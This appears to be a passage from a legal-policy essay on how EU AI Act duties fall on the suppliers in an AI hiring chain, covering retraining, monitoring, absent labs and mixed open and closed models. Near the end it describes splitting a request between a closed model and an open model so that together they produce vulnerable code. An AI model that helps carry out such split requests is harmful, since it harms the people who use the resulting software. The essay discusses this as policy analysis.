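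B must also state the agent's accuracy in its instructions. This is difficult because fine-tuning the same model twice in the same way can produce models that behave differently. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) therefore treats the expected accuracy of a system that its provider retrains as a property of the training recipe, since testing one version does not establish the accuracy of the next. If B fine-tuned five copies and their accuracy ranged from 90% to 94%, it could report that range instead of the best result. For recipes like those in the paper, a full audit takes only minutes to hours of computing.

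For the remaining questions, B might have a claim against L under Article 25(4), whose open-source exemption does not cover general-purpose models. *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* (Bertuzzi, March 2026) reported that parliamentary officials wanted to extend cooperation duties to providers of general-purpose models and penalise breaches. The law as amended in July names AI models among the things a supplier may provide.

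Under Schnurr's narrow reading, B would have no claim if it had simply downloaded the model. Schnurr would require suppliers that do have the duty to provide at least the relevant information that the buyer cannot reasonably obtain itself. This would be a fair limit for L too. B could ask how L selected its training data but could not ask L to test the model on CVs.

### What A and C can know about B's changes

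Firm A cannot inspect B's weights or hiring data, and B may refuse to share them because they are trade secrets. A can still learn much from B's instructions and the written agreement between them. A should ask which version of L's model B used, what kind of data B added, how accurate the modified model is and when B plans to retrain it. A can also send B's agent the same set of test CVs every month and check whether the answers change.

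These monthly tests matter because B can change its agent without starting the legal process again. Retraining is not a substantial modification if B planned for it and assessed it before putting the agent on the market. B might therefore retrain the model every quarter, and A might not know unless their agreement requires B to announce it.

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) describes a similar problem in a hospital. One system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first system's provider recalibrates it on newer patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The update was planned, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But the alarm system now receives estimates calibrated differently from those its provider tested it with, and it may perform worse even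 though nobody has changed it.

The same could happen in the hiring chain. Suppose B's agent marks 10% of candidates and C's marks 8%. If the marks are unrelated, 80 of every 10,000 candidates receive both. If B then retrains its agent and it starts to mark 20%, that number doubles to 160, and A's software rejects more people even though neither A nor C has changed anything.

C would know nothing about this, because it has no contract with B and may not know that B exists. It would be useful for C to know that its mark now contributes to twice as many rejections, though it does not need to know how B trained its model. Only A can tell C about the rejections. A should therefore retest the whole assistant whenever B announces an update, and share any surprising result with both suppliers.

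### When Lab L is abroad or cannot be found

The AI Act's model duties apply to any provider that places a model on the EU market, including one based outside the EU, like L. Uploading the model to a public repository there can be enough. If L qualifies for the open-source exception, though, the authorities may have no EU representative to question. B's own duties stay the same.

B is in a much worse position if L has clearly excluded the EU. Suppose L first offers the model elsewhere, under a licence that forbids its use or distribution in the EU, and B builds it into a product for European employers anyway. The European Commission would then treat B as the provider of the model, however little B had changed it. B would have to document the model's training and summarise the training data, even though it did not train the model and has never seen the data. If the model had systemic risk,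 B would also have the extra duties that apply to such models. B can check for this kind of exclusion by reading the licence before downloading the model.

L might also have closed down, or been an anonymous group from the start. B would then have nobody to ask about the training data and could expect no corrected versions. But B would still have the weights, so it could keep running the model and repair some faults itself. If M closed down and switched off its servers, C's agent would stop working until C found another model.

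B can prepare for losing contact with L by saving the exact version of the model it downloaded, the licence and all the published documentation. If B needs information that only L has and cannot get it, testing the finished agent may not be enough to comply with the Act. B should then choose another model, because somebody has to be able to answer for the screening agent and an applicant in Europe can hardly be expected to look for L.

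### A closed and an open model working together

The hiring chain combines an open-weight model from L with a closed model from M. Such combinations are realistic, since Nannini and colleagues list Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Qwen, Meta, Mistral and xAI as the main suppliers of models for agents in 2025 and 2026, and several of these companies have published model weights. The list does not show what share of agents run on open models or how many chains mix the two kinds.

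A closed and an open model used together can do things that neither does alone. In 2024, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt reported that such a pair produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases, compared with under 3% for either model separately. The models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones, but it is still hard to decide who is legally responsible for what a combination of models does.

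Someone could ask M's model for the difficult but harmless part of a program, then ask L's model to add a security flaw. M would see only an ordinary request, and L would not see either request. Each lab could still show that its model rarely produces vulnerable software.

No provider's duty under the AI Act clearly covers this pair. The answer depends largely on who combined the models:

- If a company sells the combination as a high-risk system, the company must manage the risks of the whole. In the hiring chain, this is A.
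- If a company sells the combination as a programming assistant, it is the system's provider, but writing software is not in itself a high-risk use. It would have few duties under the Act to test for this problem.
- If a person combines the models at home to attack someone, there may be no system provider at all. The law can punish the attacker, but that does not give anyone a duty to prevent the attack.

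The labs' own duties help only if their models have systemic risk. M would then have to assess and reduce that risk, and it would be reasonable to expect M to test its model together with popular open ones. L should test its model together with hosted ones before it publishes the weights. Neither lab could test its model with every other model, and L could not respond to a dangerous combination that appeared after release.

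M could respond by changing its model or blocking an account. But it would have to recognise the danger from half of the conversation, and if it refused every request that might help an attacker, it would turn away many ordinary programmers. It would therefore be unfair to make M answer for everything people do with its output. A narrower duty to test common combinations and act on the patterns it finds would be easier to defend.
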